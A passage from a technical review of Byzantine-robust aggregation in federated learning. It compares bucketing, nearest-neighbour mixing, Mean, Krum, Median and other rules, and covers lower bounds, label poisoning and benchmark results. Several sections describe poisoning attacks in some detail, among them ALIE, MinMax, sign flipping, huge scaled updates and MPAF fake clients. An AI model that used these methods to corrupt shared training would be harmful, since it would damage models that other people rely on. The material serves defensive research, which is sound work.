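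The proof uses the largest bucket size s that keeps the Byzantine share of the buckets below a limit, which is one half for Median and GeoMed and one quarter for Krum. If 5% of the clients are Byzantine, GeoMed can use buckets of nine and Krum buckets of four. As M approaches zero, the buckets grow until one bucket contains every client, and any rule then gives the same result as Mean. Krum with bucketing can therefore satisfy a definition that requires the exact average at M = 0. A server must know M to choose s this way, and the experiments used a fixed s of 2.

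The table shows test accuracy in percent on non-IID MNIST with and without bucketing. The clean runs use the split with very unequal digit frequencies, while the mimic runs use balanced digits and five attackers among 25 clients.

| Rule | Clean, no bucketing | Clean, s = 2 | Mimic, no bucketing | Mimic, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
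| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| GeoMed | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| CC | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing recovers most of the accuracy that Median and GeoMed lost in the clean runs. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that it lets models trained with these rules learn the rare digits. The scores only partly support this conclusion, because a model that recognised only the five most common digits would score about 97% on this test set. Median scores 95.59%, which is below that level, and GeoMed scores 97.34%, which is barely above it.

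Under the mimic attack, GeoMed comes within two percentage points of Mean, but Krum reaches only 53.15%. Krum still returns a single bucket, so each step uses the data of at most two clients. The test also falls outside Krum's guarantee, because five attackers can corrupt five of the 13 buckets (38%) and Krum's limit is one quarter.

A bucket of two is too small for the most extreme splits. In the example with one class per client, bucketing with s = 2 gives ten buckets, of which at most two contain a cat client. The other eight or more have an average of zero for the cat weight, so Median still returns zero. With s = 5 there are four buckets, and the two cat clients land in different ones 79% of the time. Median then returns 0.09, the same as Mean. But with only four buckets, two attackers can corrupt half of them.

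### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) chooses the updates to average by distance instead of at random. It uses the assumed M:

1. For each update, the server finds the K − M updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those K − M updates.
3. It applies the aggregation rule to the K averages.

Mixing does not change the number of vectors, so a Byzantine client still supplies one vector out of K. An honest client's average may include Byzantine updates, but only those among the nearest to its own update.

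The worked example, with honest updates (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (9, 6) and the Byzantine update (14, −32), shows the best case for mixing. With an assumed M of 1, each honest client's four nearest updates, counting its own, are the four honest ones, so mixing gives each of them the exact honest average, (4, 3). The Byzantine update becomes (5.25, −6.5). Krum, Median, GeoMed and TrimmedMean all return (4, 3) from these mixed updates, but none did before mixing.

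NNM also helps in the clean example with one class per client. With an assumed M of 5, the server replaces each client's update with an average of 15 of the 20 updates. Most of these averages include at least one cat client, and if the server breaks ties at random, Median will nearly always return between 0.06 and 0.12 for the cat weight instead of zero. Mean returns 0.09. If the assumed M is zero, the server replaces every update with the average of all 20, and any of these rules gives the same result as Mean.

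Mixing does not remove attackers who stay close to the honest average. Suppose five of 20 clients send the ALIE vector h + z·s, and the honest updates are all equally far from one another. For z below 1, the five copies are closer to every honest update than the other honest updates are. Each honest client therefore averages five attack vectors with ten honest updates. Its average contains a third of the shift, as do the attackers' own averages, so the rule returns about h + z·s/3. This is much better than the full shift that Krum can return without mixing, but slightly worse than the quarter that Mean returns.

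The theoretical result is that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, the same rule after NNM has a coefficient of at most

8·M/(K − M)·(κ + 1)

The bound with NNM falls to zero when the Byzantine fraction does, as the definition of a robust aggregator requires, but it is loose at higher fractions. For Krum with 20 clients, NNM lowers the proven bound from 6.3 to 3.1 when one client is an attacker, but raises it from 9 to 26.7 when five are. The good results at high Byzantine fractions therefore come from experiments.

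The main test in *Fixing by Mixing* trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, on a Dirichlet split with alpha = 0.1. At each step, the ALIE and IPM attackers searched for the strength that moved the aggregate farthest from the honest average. SF attackers sent the negative of the honest average. All runs used client momentum with β = 0.9, so the rows without mixing show how well momentum works without it. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

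| Rule | ALIE | IPM | LF | SF | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 |
| Krum, bucketing | 44.78 | 36.10 | 56.21 | 47.54 | 94.92 |
| Krum, NNM | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 |
| GeoMed | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 |
| GeoMed, bucketing | 39.83 | 44.73 | 96.22 | 91.30 | 97.68 |
| GeoMed, NNM | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 |
| Median | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 |
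| Median, bucketing | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 |
| Median, NNM | 80.52 | 75.20 | 93.42 | 85.10 | 97.38 |
| TrimmedMean | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 |
| TrimmedMean, bucketing | 55.86 | 42.80 | 70.16 | 50.96 | 94.43 |
| TrimmedMean, NNM | 79.04 | 79.91 | 94.75 | 84.78 | 96.02 |

Each rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks was between 70% and 79% with NNM, between 36% and 43% with bucketing, and between 10% and 58% with momentum alone. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.03%, so even the best combination lost 19 points under its worst attack. These figures are somewhat inflated because they record the highest accuracy at any point in the run, even if the model later collapsed.

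GeoMed's accuracy under ALIE fell from 92.01% to 81.26% with NNM and to 39.83% with bucketing. Bucketing probably did so badly because grouping 17 clients in pairs makes nine buckets, and four attackers can corrupt four of them. With nine buckets, TrimmedMean discards the four highest and four lowest values, which leaves only the median, so its scores with bucketing are identical to Median's.

*Fixing by Mixing* reports the same pattern on MNIST with four attackers at alpha = 1 and alpha = 10. Its tests omit the harder combinations, covering six attackers only at alpha = 1 and 10, and eight only at alpha = 10. With six or more attackers out of 17 workers, bucketing cannot even group inputs in pairs, so those tests compare NNM only with the plain rules.

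On CIFAR-10, the experiments covered only alpha = 1 and 10 because the task is harder. With two attackers using ALIE, bucketing with GeoMed ended near 10% accuracy at alpha = 1 and barely reached 30% at alpha = 10. Bucketing with Median stayed near 10% at both levels. NNM did much better than bucketing, and every rule combined with NNM improved clearly from alpha = 1 to alpha = 10. Label flipping did little damage compared with ALIE.

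In their tests of PRODIGY, Ergisi and colleagues combined every existing robust rule with NNM on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, and none of these rules kept accuracy above 26% under its worst attack. NNM's results on MNIST therefore do not carry over to a harder task with equally heterogeneous clients.

### Why some error must remain

Better mixing cannot solve the problem completely, because an honest client with unusual data and a Byzantine client can send exactly the same updates. Suppose 20 clients train a model with a single weight, w. Five clients send gradients of the loss (w − 3)²/2 and the other 15 send gradients of w²/2. The server knows that five clients are Byzantine, but not which ones. Two explanations fit:

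- The five unusual clients are honest, and five of the other 15 are Byzantine clients imitating their neighbours. The average honest loss is then lowest at w = 1.
- The five unusual clients are Byzantine. The average honest loss is then lowest at w = 0.

The server receives the same updates in both cases, in every round. Any w it returns is at least 0.5 from one of the two minima, so the squared gradient of the honest loss is at least 0.25 in one of the cases. In the case where the unusual clients are honest, ζ² is 2, so the unavoidable squared gradient is ζ²/8.

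Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general form. For any algorithm, there are clients with heterogeneity at most ζ² for which the squared gradient of the final model is at least of the order of

(M/K)·ζ²

If the average loss has curvature μ, the excess loss is at least on the order of (M/K)·ζ²/μ. More rounds, larger batches and client momentum do not lower this bound. Memory helps on IID data because honest clients behave alike in the long run, but on non-IID data they differ permanently.

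The lower bound also limits what a repair can achieve. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with a robust aggregator and client momentum reaches a squared gradient of order c·(M/K)·ζ². This matches the lower bound up to constants, so only the constants can be improved. They still matter in practice, because the lower bound for the example above is ζ²/8, while the proven upper bound for Krum with NNM at the same Byzantine fraction is 26.7·ζ², over 200 times as high.

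### When one model fits every client

The error disappears if the clients' data differ but one model suits them all. Karimireddy and colleagues replace the fixed bound ζ² with a condition that ties the differences between clients to the length of the average gradient:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Fₖ − ∇F‖² ≤ B²·‖∇F‖²

At a minimum of the average loss, ∇F is zero, so every honest client's gradient must also be zero. This can happen when the model has enough parameters to fit all the clients' training data at once. As training proceeds, the honest gradients shrink towards zero together, and a Byzantine update stands out unless it shrinks with them. The definition does not let the aggregation rule depend on ρ² because the rule must adapt as the spread of the gradients shrinks.

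Under this condition, they prove that training reaches a true stationary point despite the attackers, provided that

B² < 1/(60·c·M/K)

If a quarter of the clients are Byzantine and c is 1, B² must be below 1/15, but it is 9 in the example with one class per client.

The lower bound also applies to a single complete model shared by all clients. If clients shared only the layers that turn an image into features, and each trained its own final layer, the best shared layers might differ less from client to client. But the more an honest client with unusual data needed different features, the harder it would be to tell from an attacker.

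### A lower breakdown point

Until 2023, theory set the maximum Byzantine fraction at one half, even for clients with very different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the limit can be much lower. They combine the two ways of measuring heterogeneity:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Fₖ − ∇F‖² ≤ ζ² + B²·‖∇F‖²

The second term is necessary even for simple problems. Suppose two clients train a model with one weight, w, where the first client has the loss w²/2 and the second has a constant loss. Their gradients are w and 0, so the average gradient is w/2 and the mean squared distance from it is w²/4. This grows without limit as w grows, so no fixed ζ² bounds it. But the square of the average gradient is also w²/4, so the condition holds with ζ² = 0 and B² = 1.

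For strongly convex losses and a positive ζ², Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

M/K < 1/(2 + B²)

With B² = 0 this is the familiar 50%. With B² = 1 the limit is 33%, and with B² = 2 it is 25%. Below the limit, the excess loss that no algorithm can avoid is at least

(1/(8μ)) · M/(K − (2 + B²)·M) · ζ²

which grows quickly near the limit. With 20 clients and five attackers, the middle fraction is 0.5 for B² = 0, 1 for B² = 1 and 2 for B² = 1.5. It has no upper limit as B² approaches 2.

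The example with one class per client gives an intuition for the formula. Suppose there are 20 honest clients, two for each of ten classes. Images of one class affect only the weights from that class's feature, so gradients from different classes are at right angles, and B² is 9 throughout training. The formula then puts the limit on the attackers' share of clients at 1/11. One attacker among 21 clients is below this limit, and two among 22 reach it exactly.

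Counting clients gives the same threshold. If two attackers send gradients from cat images labelled as dogs, there are as many attackers as honest clients with cats. No other client has cats, so the server cannot tell which pair is honest. In general, when classes are equally common and each client has only one class, the attackers reach the limit when there are as many of them as honest clients with any one class. The example does not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions, because its loss is not strongly convex and its ζ² is zero.

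When a model fits every client's data, ζ² is zero and the error floor disappears, but a large B² still limits how many attackers training can withstand.

Allouah and colleagues tested the limit by training logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers flipping signs. They combined NNM with each of Krum, Median, GeoMed and TrimmedMean. All four combinations failed with four or more attackers, when more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The formula gives a limit of one quarter at B² = 2.

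The counting argument implies that a single attacker could be enough in this test, because each digit has only one honest client. But real digits share many pixels, so clients with other digits also provide some evidence, and sign flipping does not target one digit. The four existing rules tested fail when well under half of the clients are attackers, but four rules and one attack cannot establish that every rule would fail at that point.

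A matching guarantee exists for training with full gradients. If a rule has coefficient κ and κ·B² is below 1, the average squared gradient falls to at most

κ·ζ²/(1 − κ·B²)

The smallest possible κ is M/(K − 2M), which makes the condition exactly M/K < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieves this κ. With five attackers among 20 clients, Krum with NNM has a proven κ of 26.7, so the condition would require B² to be below 0.04.

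The factor 1 − κ·B² also appears in the convergence rate. When κ = 0.5 and B² = 1, this factor is one half, so the guarantee requires about twice as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, but they leave open whether every robust method must slow training.

### Momentum on the server

Client momentum requires each client to store a vector from one round to the next, which is awkward for devices that take part only occasionally. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, move the memory to the server. Clients send ordinary gradients, and the server aggregates them into a vector a before applying momentum:

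1. z ← β·z + a
2. w ← w − η·(β·z + a)

Following an earlier paper, they argue that client momentum is also the wrong choice for non-IID data, because the clients' stored vectors drift apart and can break the aggregation rule. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the text dataset Sentiment140, they report that server momentum converged faster and reached higher accuracy than existing methods in most IID and non-IID settings.

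Client momentum removes sampling noise but leaves the differences between honest clients in place. The bound in *Fixing by Mixing* does not suggest that momentum increases those differences. Removing noise can still do harm when clients hold different data, because symmetric noise moves Median closer to Mean, as Chen and colleagues proved. Ergisi and colleagues found mixed results on non-IID data, which suggests that whether client momentum helps depends on the aggregation rule and the attack.

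Server momentum cannot correct a biased aggregate. If the aggregation rule's output contains the same shift in every round, momentum amplifies that shift and a steady gradient by the same factor, 1/(1 − β). This is consistent with the Blades paper, where server momentum did little against the ALIE attack. Xu and colleagues write that the underlying aggregation rule limits their method's resilience.

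Their convergence proof assumes away the hardest part of the non-IID problem. It requires the expected aggregate to point in roughly the right direction at every model:

⟨E[a], ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ (1 − sin γ)·‖∇F(w)‖²

for some angle γ below 90 degrees. Xu and colleagues cite proofs that Krum and GeoMed satisfy this, but those proofs assume IID data. In the example with five unusual clients among 20, no rule can satisfy it. At w = 0.5, the honest gradient is −0.5 if the unusual clients are honest and 0.5 if they are Byzantine. The server receives the same updates either way, and no single number has the right sign in both cases.

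## When plain averaging does better than a robust rule

The limits on robust rules assume that a Byzantine client can send any update, but many plausible attackers cannot. An attacker who can change the labels on a client's training data, but not the software that computes the update, can send only what that software computes from the data with the changed labels. Against such an attacker, Mean sometimes does better than robust rules.

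### Label flipping in the 2023 study

The table shows the test accuracies, in percent, that Li and colleagues measured on non-IID data when five of the 20 clients flipped their labels.

| Rule | MNIST, FedSGD | MNIST, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, FedSGD | CIFAR-10, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.45 | 87.02 | 67.98 | 51.60 |
| Krum | 82.07 | 58.06 | 10.00 | 26.98 |
| GeoMed | 58.16 | 48.15 | 10.00 | 24.19 |
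| AutoGM | 59.99 | 49.09 | 18.18 | 20.30 |
| Median | 72.12 | 91.09 | 10.00 | 45.22 |
| TrimmedMean | 77.19 | 93.03 | 10.00 | 47.92 |
| CC | 79.46 | 87.00 | 67.79 | 52.41 |
| Clustering | 80.95 | 87.70 | 66.35 | 49.43 |
| ClippedClustering | 85.28 | 94.74 | 64.48 | 50.77 |

On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, Mean has the highest accuracy, while Median and TrimmedMean do no better than guessing. On MNIST with FedAvg, Median, TrimmedMean and ClippedClustering all beat Mean by four to eight points.

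The clean runs help explain the difference. Flipped labels lowered Mean's accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and by 10 points on MNIST with FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, Median had already failed in the clean run, so the attack could not make it worse. On MNIST with FedAvg, Median's clean accuracy was only seven points below Mean's, a smaller gap than the drop flipped labels caused in Mean.

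CC is within one point of Mean in all four columns. As in many of the other tests, it probably clipped little.

### Why wrong labels do limited damage

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses poisoned clients that follow the training procedure exactly but have wrong labels on some or all of their data. One example is a spam filter that an organisation trains on its users' email, where attackers mark the spam they receive as legitimate.

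They prove that such updates have limited length for softmax regression, a model with a single layer of weights that converts class scores into probabilities. For an example with feature vector a, the gradient for the weights of class c is

(p_c − y_c)·a

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A wrong label only moves the 1 to a different class. The factor in brackets stays between −1 and 1, and the whole gradient is never longer than 2‖a‖. For neural networks they have no such proof, but the poisoned gradients they measured during training also stayed bounded.

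Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's full gradient and the honest average, and H the largest such distance for an honest client. In the earlier example with ten classes and two honest clients per class, every honest update starts 0.9 away from the average, so H starts at 0.9. If we add a client that labels all its cats as dogs, A is about 1.0. A rule that flags distant updates can hardly distinguish this client from the honest ones.

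With Mean, the error in one round is

Mean − honest average = (M/K)·(poisoned average − honest average)

so for full gradients its length is at most (M/K)·A. H does not appear, because Mean discards no honest update. For a robust rule, Peng and colleagues assume an error of at most q·H, where q depends on the rule. They prove that q cannot be below (M/K)/(1 − 2M/K) when less than a third of the clients are poisoned.

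After long training, the bound on the average squared gradient is of order (M/K)²·A² for Mean and q²·H² for the robust rule, with the same constants. Mean therefore has the better guarantee when

(M/K)·A < q·H

If one client in ten is poisoned, q is at least 0.125, so Mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule as long as A is below 1.25·H. On IID data, H is close to zero while A is not, so a robust rule has the better guarantee.

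When A and H are of the same order, the bounds are those in the next table, which omits constants. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average of those that remain.

| Rule | Bound on the squared gradient | M/K = 0.1 | M/K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (M/K)²·H² | 0.010·H² | 0.063·H² |
| TrimmedMean | (M/K)²·H² / (1 − 2M/K)² | 0.016·H² | 0.25·H² |
| FABA | (M/K)²·H² / (1 − 3M/K)² | 0.020·H² | 1.0·H² |
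| CC | (M/K)·H² | 0.10·H² | 0.25·H² |

Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (M/K)²·H² in this case, unless it is given the list of poisoned clients. Mean matches this limit at any poisoned fraction. The table compares guarantees, but the rules may do better in practice.

The comparison depends on A being close to H. For softmax regression with nine honest clients, each holding a different one of the ten classes, the proofs allow A to be about eight times H, which would make Mean's bound about 60 times larger than it appears in the table. The measured values of A and H were much closer together, so the practical case for Mean depends on those measurements as well as the theorem.

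The theory covers clients that send one gradient per round, with momentum. In FedAvg, a poisoned client may be able to lengthen its update by training on more data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that updates grew steadily longer with the number of mislabelled examples. Each client in their study makes a fixed number of passes through its data, so more examples mean more local steps. They recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset as a simple defence.

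### Tests with one poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients, one of them poisoned. They varied the Dirichlet alpha and the probability that the poisoned client flipped a label. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, clusters the clients' gradients and discards the cluster that looks poisoned. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

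| Alpha | Labels flipped | Mean | CC | FABA | LFighter | TrimmedMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.72 | 92.26 | 89.96 | 93.77 | 88.91 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.56 | 90.39 | 86.01 | 83.99 | 77.08 |
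| 0.01 | 100% | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

At alpha = 0.01, Mean has the highest accuracy in every row, mainly because the other rules do worse even when all labels are correct. Flipping every label lowers Mean's accuracy by 9.5 points and TrimmedMean's by only 7.5, but TrimmedMean starts 14.5 points behind. Unlike in the 2023 study, TrimmedMean evidently did discard values in these clean runs, and removing the highest and lowest of ten values was enough to cause that 14.5-point gap.

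At alpha = 0.1, Mean has no such advantage when the client flips all its labels. FABA and LFighter score about 11 points higher than Mean, probably because they exclude the poisoned client and the other clients still hold enough images of its digits. FABA does better with all labels flipped (94.26%) than with 60% flipped (89.96%), likely because it discards the fully poisoned client, which is the farthest from the average, but discards an honest client when the poisoning is milder.

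In a more extreme split, each client held all the images of one digit or, for CIFAR-10, one class. Mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and both neural networks, but it was less accurate than without an attack. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no other client had images of the poisoned client's class. With two or three poisoned clients, Mean was still generally the most accurate.

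Peng and colleagues recommend Mean when the clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the poison disturbs the gradients no more than that heterogeneity does. This advice would be hard to apply because the server has no access to the clients' data and no way to know which clients are poisoned. The tests also did not include bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing, which might have reduced the robust rules' losses.

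### How many clients an attacker can control

Most of the experiments so far give the attacker control of 10% to 45% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that such fractions are unrealistic in deployed systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. They put the practical maximum at 0.1% for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and alter updates, based on earlier surveys and discussions with experts.

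Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices. At about $25 each, the price the paper gives, buying them would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of keeping the malicious software working and hidden. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an attacker with that many devices could make money more directly, for example through advertising fraud or ransomware.

The paper tested Mean with thousands of clients, of which the server sampled 25 to 50 per round. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent malicious updates. For FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports a ten-point drop in accuracy from malicious updates, but its results section reports a drop of about two points.

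These results probably make Mean look safer against malicious updates than it is, because the study records the highest accuracy reached in any round. A model that reached 83% and then collapsed would still score 83%. If 0.01% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients per round, the chance of selecting at least one attacker is 0.5% in a single round but 99% over 1,000 rounds.

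Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, dispute the fractions themselves. An attacker need not break into real phones, because one computer can run many emulated phones that join the training as fake clients. These clients have no genuine data, but the server sends them the current model w. The attacker picks a random, useless model w′ and has every fake client send

λ·(w′ − w)

with λ set to one million. All the fake clients pull towards the same useless model in every round, so their effects add up.

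In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones were enough to reduce Mean to random guessing on all three datasets. TrimmedMean lost 32 points on a dataset of shopping records with 100 fake clients (9% of the total) and 49 points with 250 (20%). The server had the number of fake clients and trimmed accordingly. Cao and Gong also object that robustness concerns the worst case, because a single compromised client can ruin the final model if the server selects it near the end of training.

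The two papers make different assumptions about who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts, and argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. Their fractions of compromised clients fit a very large app that checks whether each client is a genuine device, while Cao and Gong's attack fits a smaller or more open service where anyone can register. Cao and Gong simulated the training but did not test whether fake clients could get past a real operator's checks.

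Neither argument fits a group of banks or hospitals well. They have at most about 100 members, so a single compromised member is at least about 1% of the clients, but the operator knows every member and can refuse fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider malicious updates unlikely here because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In their tests with 50 such clients, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging.

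Later work has not settled the question. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) treats fake clients as a realistic threat. It places attacks on a spectrum ordered by cost and impact, with Cao and Gong's at one end as the simplest kind, which needs the least knowledge and access.

### One large update

Mean is a reasonable choice only if attackers cannot send arbitrary updates. In the 2023 study, Mean failed in every run under Noise or IPM with ε = 100. Shejwalkar and colleagues attack Mean by multiplying a harmful update by a number such as 10²⁰, and they acknowledge that the model stops learning once the server selects one such client. A software fault that produces a huge update could have the same effect.

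Norm bounding, the protection that needs the least computation, shortens any update above a fixed length and then takes the plain average. It keeps every honest client's contribution and needs about as much computation as Mean. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with at most 1% of clients compromised, it protected the model about as well as TrimmedMean and MultiKrum. It was less effective against larger numbers of fake clients. When Cao and Gong combined it with TrimmedMean on images of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or norm bounding.

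Shortened updates can still pull the average off course. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, calculate this error for CC. If the Byzantine clients all send distant updates in the same direction, the squared error is

(M/K)/(1 − 2M/K) × spread of the honest updates

even when the server sets the radius from the true spread, which it cannot observe. With five attackers among 20 clients, the error is half the honest spread. Wang and colleagues propose ignoring distant updates completely, which removes this pull but can also exclude honest clients with unusual data if the radius is too small. With Mean, the error has no upper limit, so an operator who relies on it must be able to verify that every client computes its update with the agreed software.

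## Tests on newer benchmarks and on hospital data, 2024–2026

The 2023 study ran each combination once, on one IID and one very skewed split of each dataset. Researchers have since built shared software, including Blades, ByzFL and FLPoison, for repeating such comparisons under other conditions. A recent audit tested the rules on medical records from different hospitals, using the natural split between hospitals instead of an artificial one.

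### Blades and ByzFL

In Blades, posted in 2022 and published in 2024, Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials and compared six robust rules: Median, TrimmedMean, GeoMed, ClippedClustering, DnC and SignGuard. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates farthest out in that direction. SignGuard filters out updates of unusual length, then clusters the rest by their shares of positive and negative coordinates.

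The experiments used 60 clients each for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. UCI-HAR holds phone-sensor recordings of 30 volunteers walking, sitting or lying down, and each volunteer was one client. Up to 40% of the clients were attackers. They used the attacks from the 2023 study plus MinMax, which moves the attackers' vector as far as possible from the honest average while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. All aggregation rules used the same learning rates.

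The results repeat much of the 2023 ranking. Median, TrimmedMean and GeoMed failed under several attacks, while ClippedClustering lost little accuracy under most of them. The results also depended on the training algorithm again. On Fashion MNIST with FedSGD, SF did little harm to any rule even with 30% attackers, but with FedAvg and 20 local steps it made four of the six rules fail with only 15%. ALIE and MinMax did more damage with FedSGD than with FedAvg.

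DnC and SignGuard show why a rule needs testing under both algorithms. Their inventors had reported robustness against up to 20% attackers under FedSGD. With FedAvg on Fashion MNIST, DnC failed when 5% of the clients used SF. SignGuard stopped the standard ALIE and MinMax attacks, but Li and colleagues got past it by changing the signs of coordinates in the attackers' updates while keeping the overall share of positive ones the same.

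Under ALIE on CIFAR-10 without momentum, Mean had the highest accuracy of the five rules in the published table at all three attacker fractions, with 86.05% at 10% attackers, 82.89% at 15% and 73.50% at 20%. ClippedClustering was within one percentage point of Mean each time. In the 2023 study, both rules had collapsed under ALIE with FedSGD but not with FedAvg.

Blades provides less evidence about unequal data. Its main comparison on the two image datasets used IID clients, and it varied the Dirichlet alpha only in runs with the ALIE attack. The agreement between Blades and the 2023 study, which share authors, therefore mostly concerns IID data.

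*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library and gives only one example result, so it does not rank aggregation rules. The library can split data among clients with a Dirichlet partition or with a parameter gamma, where gamma = 0 makes the clients' data differ most. It also tunes the strength of the ALIE and IPM attacks against the rule under test, using a search like the one in *Fixing by Mixing*.

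The example combines TrimmedMean with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing, for ten honest clients and a small, varying number of attackers. With two attackers and gamma = 0, the combination did well against the tuned ALIE attack but poorly against the other two. González and colleagues therefore score a rule by its result under the most damaging attack. However, for each attack they record the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the score does not reflect any later collapse in accuracy.

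### FLPoison and a different ranking

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built FLPoison and used it to test 17 defences against 15 attacks, in 2,040 combinations. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with balanced IID clients and with a Dirichlet split at alpha = 0.5, which is much less skewed than the 2023 study's split at alpha = 0.1. Besides FedSGD, they used FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1, which adds the aggregated weight change to the model, as FedAvg does in the 2023 study.

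Eight of the attacks are designed to reduce the model's overall accuracy: random noise, SF, ALIE, IPM, mimic, MinMax, the closely related MinSum, and one built to get past Krum. The table gives each rule's average accuracy over these attacks with FedSGD on CIFAR-10, next to its average over the six attack settings of the 2023 study.

| Rule | 2023 study, IID | FLPoison, IID | 2023 study, alpha = 0.1 | FLPoison, alpha = 0.5 |
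|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.8 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 52.0 | 65.8 | 11.3 | 43.9 |
| GeoMed | 46.1 | 66.7 | 12.5 | 63.4 |
| Median | 37.7 | 71.4 | 10.0 | 61.0 |
| TrimmedMean | 39.3 | 62.6 | 10.0 | 56.1 |
| CC | 29.6 | 62.0 | 31.3 | 54.3 |

FLPoison ranks the six rules differently from the 2023 study. On IID data, Median moves from fifth place to first. On non-IID data, Mean had the highest average in the 2023 study but comes fifth in FLPoison, ahead of only Krum. Non-IID data hurt Krum badly in both studies, but the results differ for Median and GeoMed, which lose 28 and 34 points in the 2023 study and only about 10 and 3 in FLPoison.

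The milder split probably explains much of this. At alpha = 0.5 most clients hold some images of most classes, so the middle value of a coordinate still reflects them. The attacks also differ. FLPoison set ALIE's strength with the standard formula, and on IID CIFAR-10 the attack lowered the average accuracy over all defences only from 74.7% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strength needs manual tuning. They also gave some defences a lower learning rate on non-IID data because those defences converged slowly, whereas the 2023 study used one rate for every rule.

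On MNIST, the small attacks were much stronger when clients had non-IID data. With FedSGD, average accuracy over all defences fell from 88.7% with IID data to 31.6% with non-IID data under ALIE, and from 87.2% to 27.6% under MinMax. Without an attack it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the split alone had little effect. This fits the earlier argument that malicious updates are harder to detect when honest updates are widely spread.

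The benefit of local training seen earlier also appears here. On non-IID CIFAR-10, all six rules in the table had a higher average with FedOpt than with FedSGD, and Krum's average rose from 43.9% to 57.5%. The FedOpt runs lasted longer, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

Bucketing combined with Krum had the lowest average of all the defences with results on both datasets. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it reached 24.2%, compared with 43.9% for Krum alone. Attackers probably spoiled more buckets than Krum can tolerate.

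FLTrust was the best defence on non-IID data with FedSGD, with 88.3% on MNIST and 69.3% on CIFAR-10. Its server computes its own update from a small clean dataset. The server then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update, and gives no weight to updates that point away. The proofs that some error must remain assume a server that sees only the clients' updates, so they do not cover a server that also has trusted data. In these tests the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. If the server's sample lacked some classes, it could give too little weight to clients that hold those classes.

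### An audit on data from real hospitals

Malkani tested the rules on three medical datasets from FLamby, a benchmark that keeps each institution's records separate. The study is a new single-author preprint. It uses only linear models, in one case on top of fixed image features, so its results may not carry over to neural networks trained end to end.

| Dataset | Clients and shares of the training data | Model | Measure |
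|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Four hospitals: Cleveland 40.9%, Hungary 35.4%, VA (US veterans) 17.5%, Switzerland 6.2% | Logistic regression | Accuracy |
| Breast cancer | Six regions, from 28.6% (Northeast US) to 4.6% (Canada) | Linear survival model | Concordance index |
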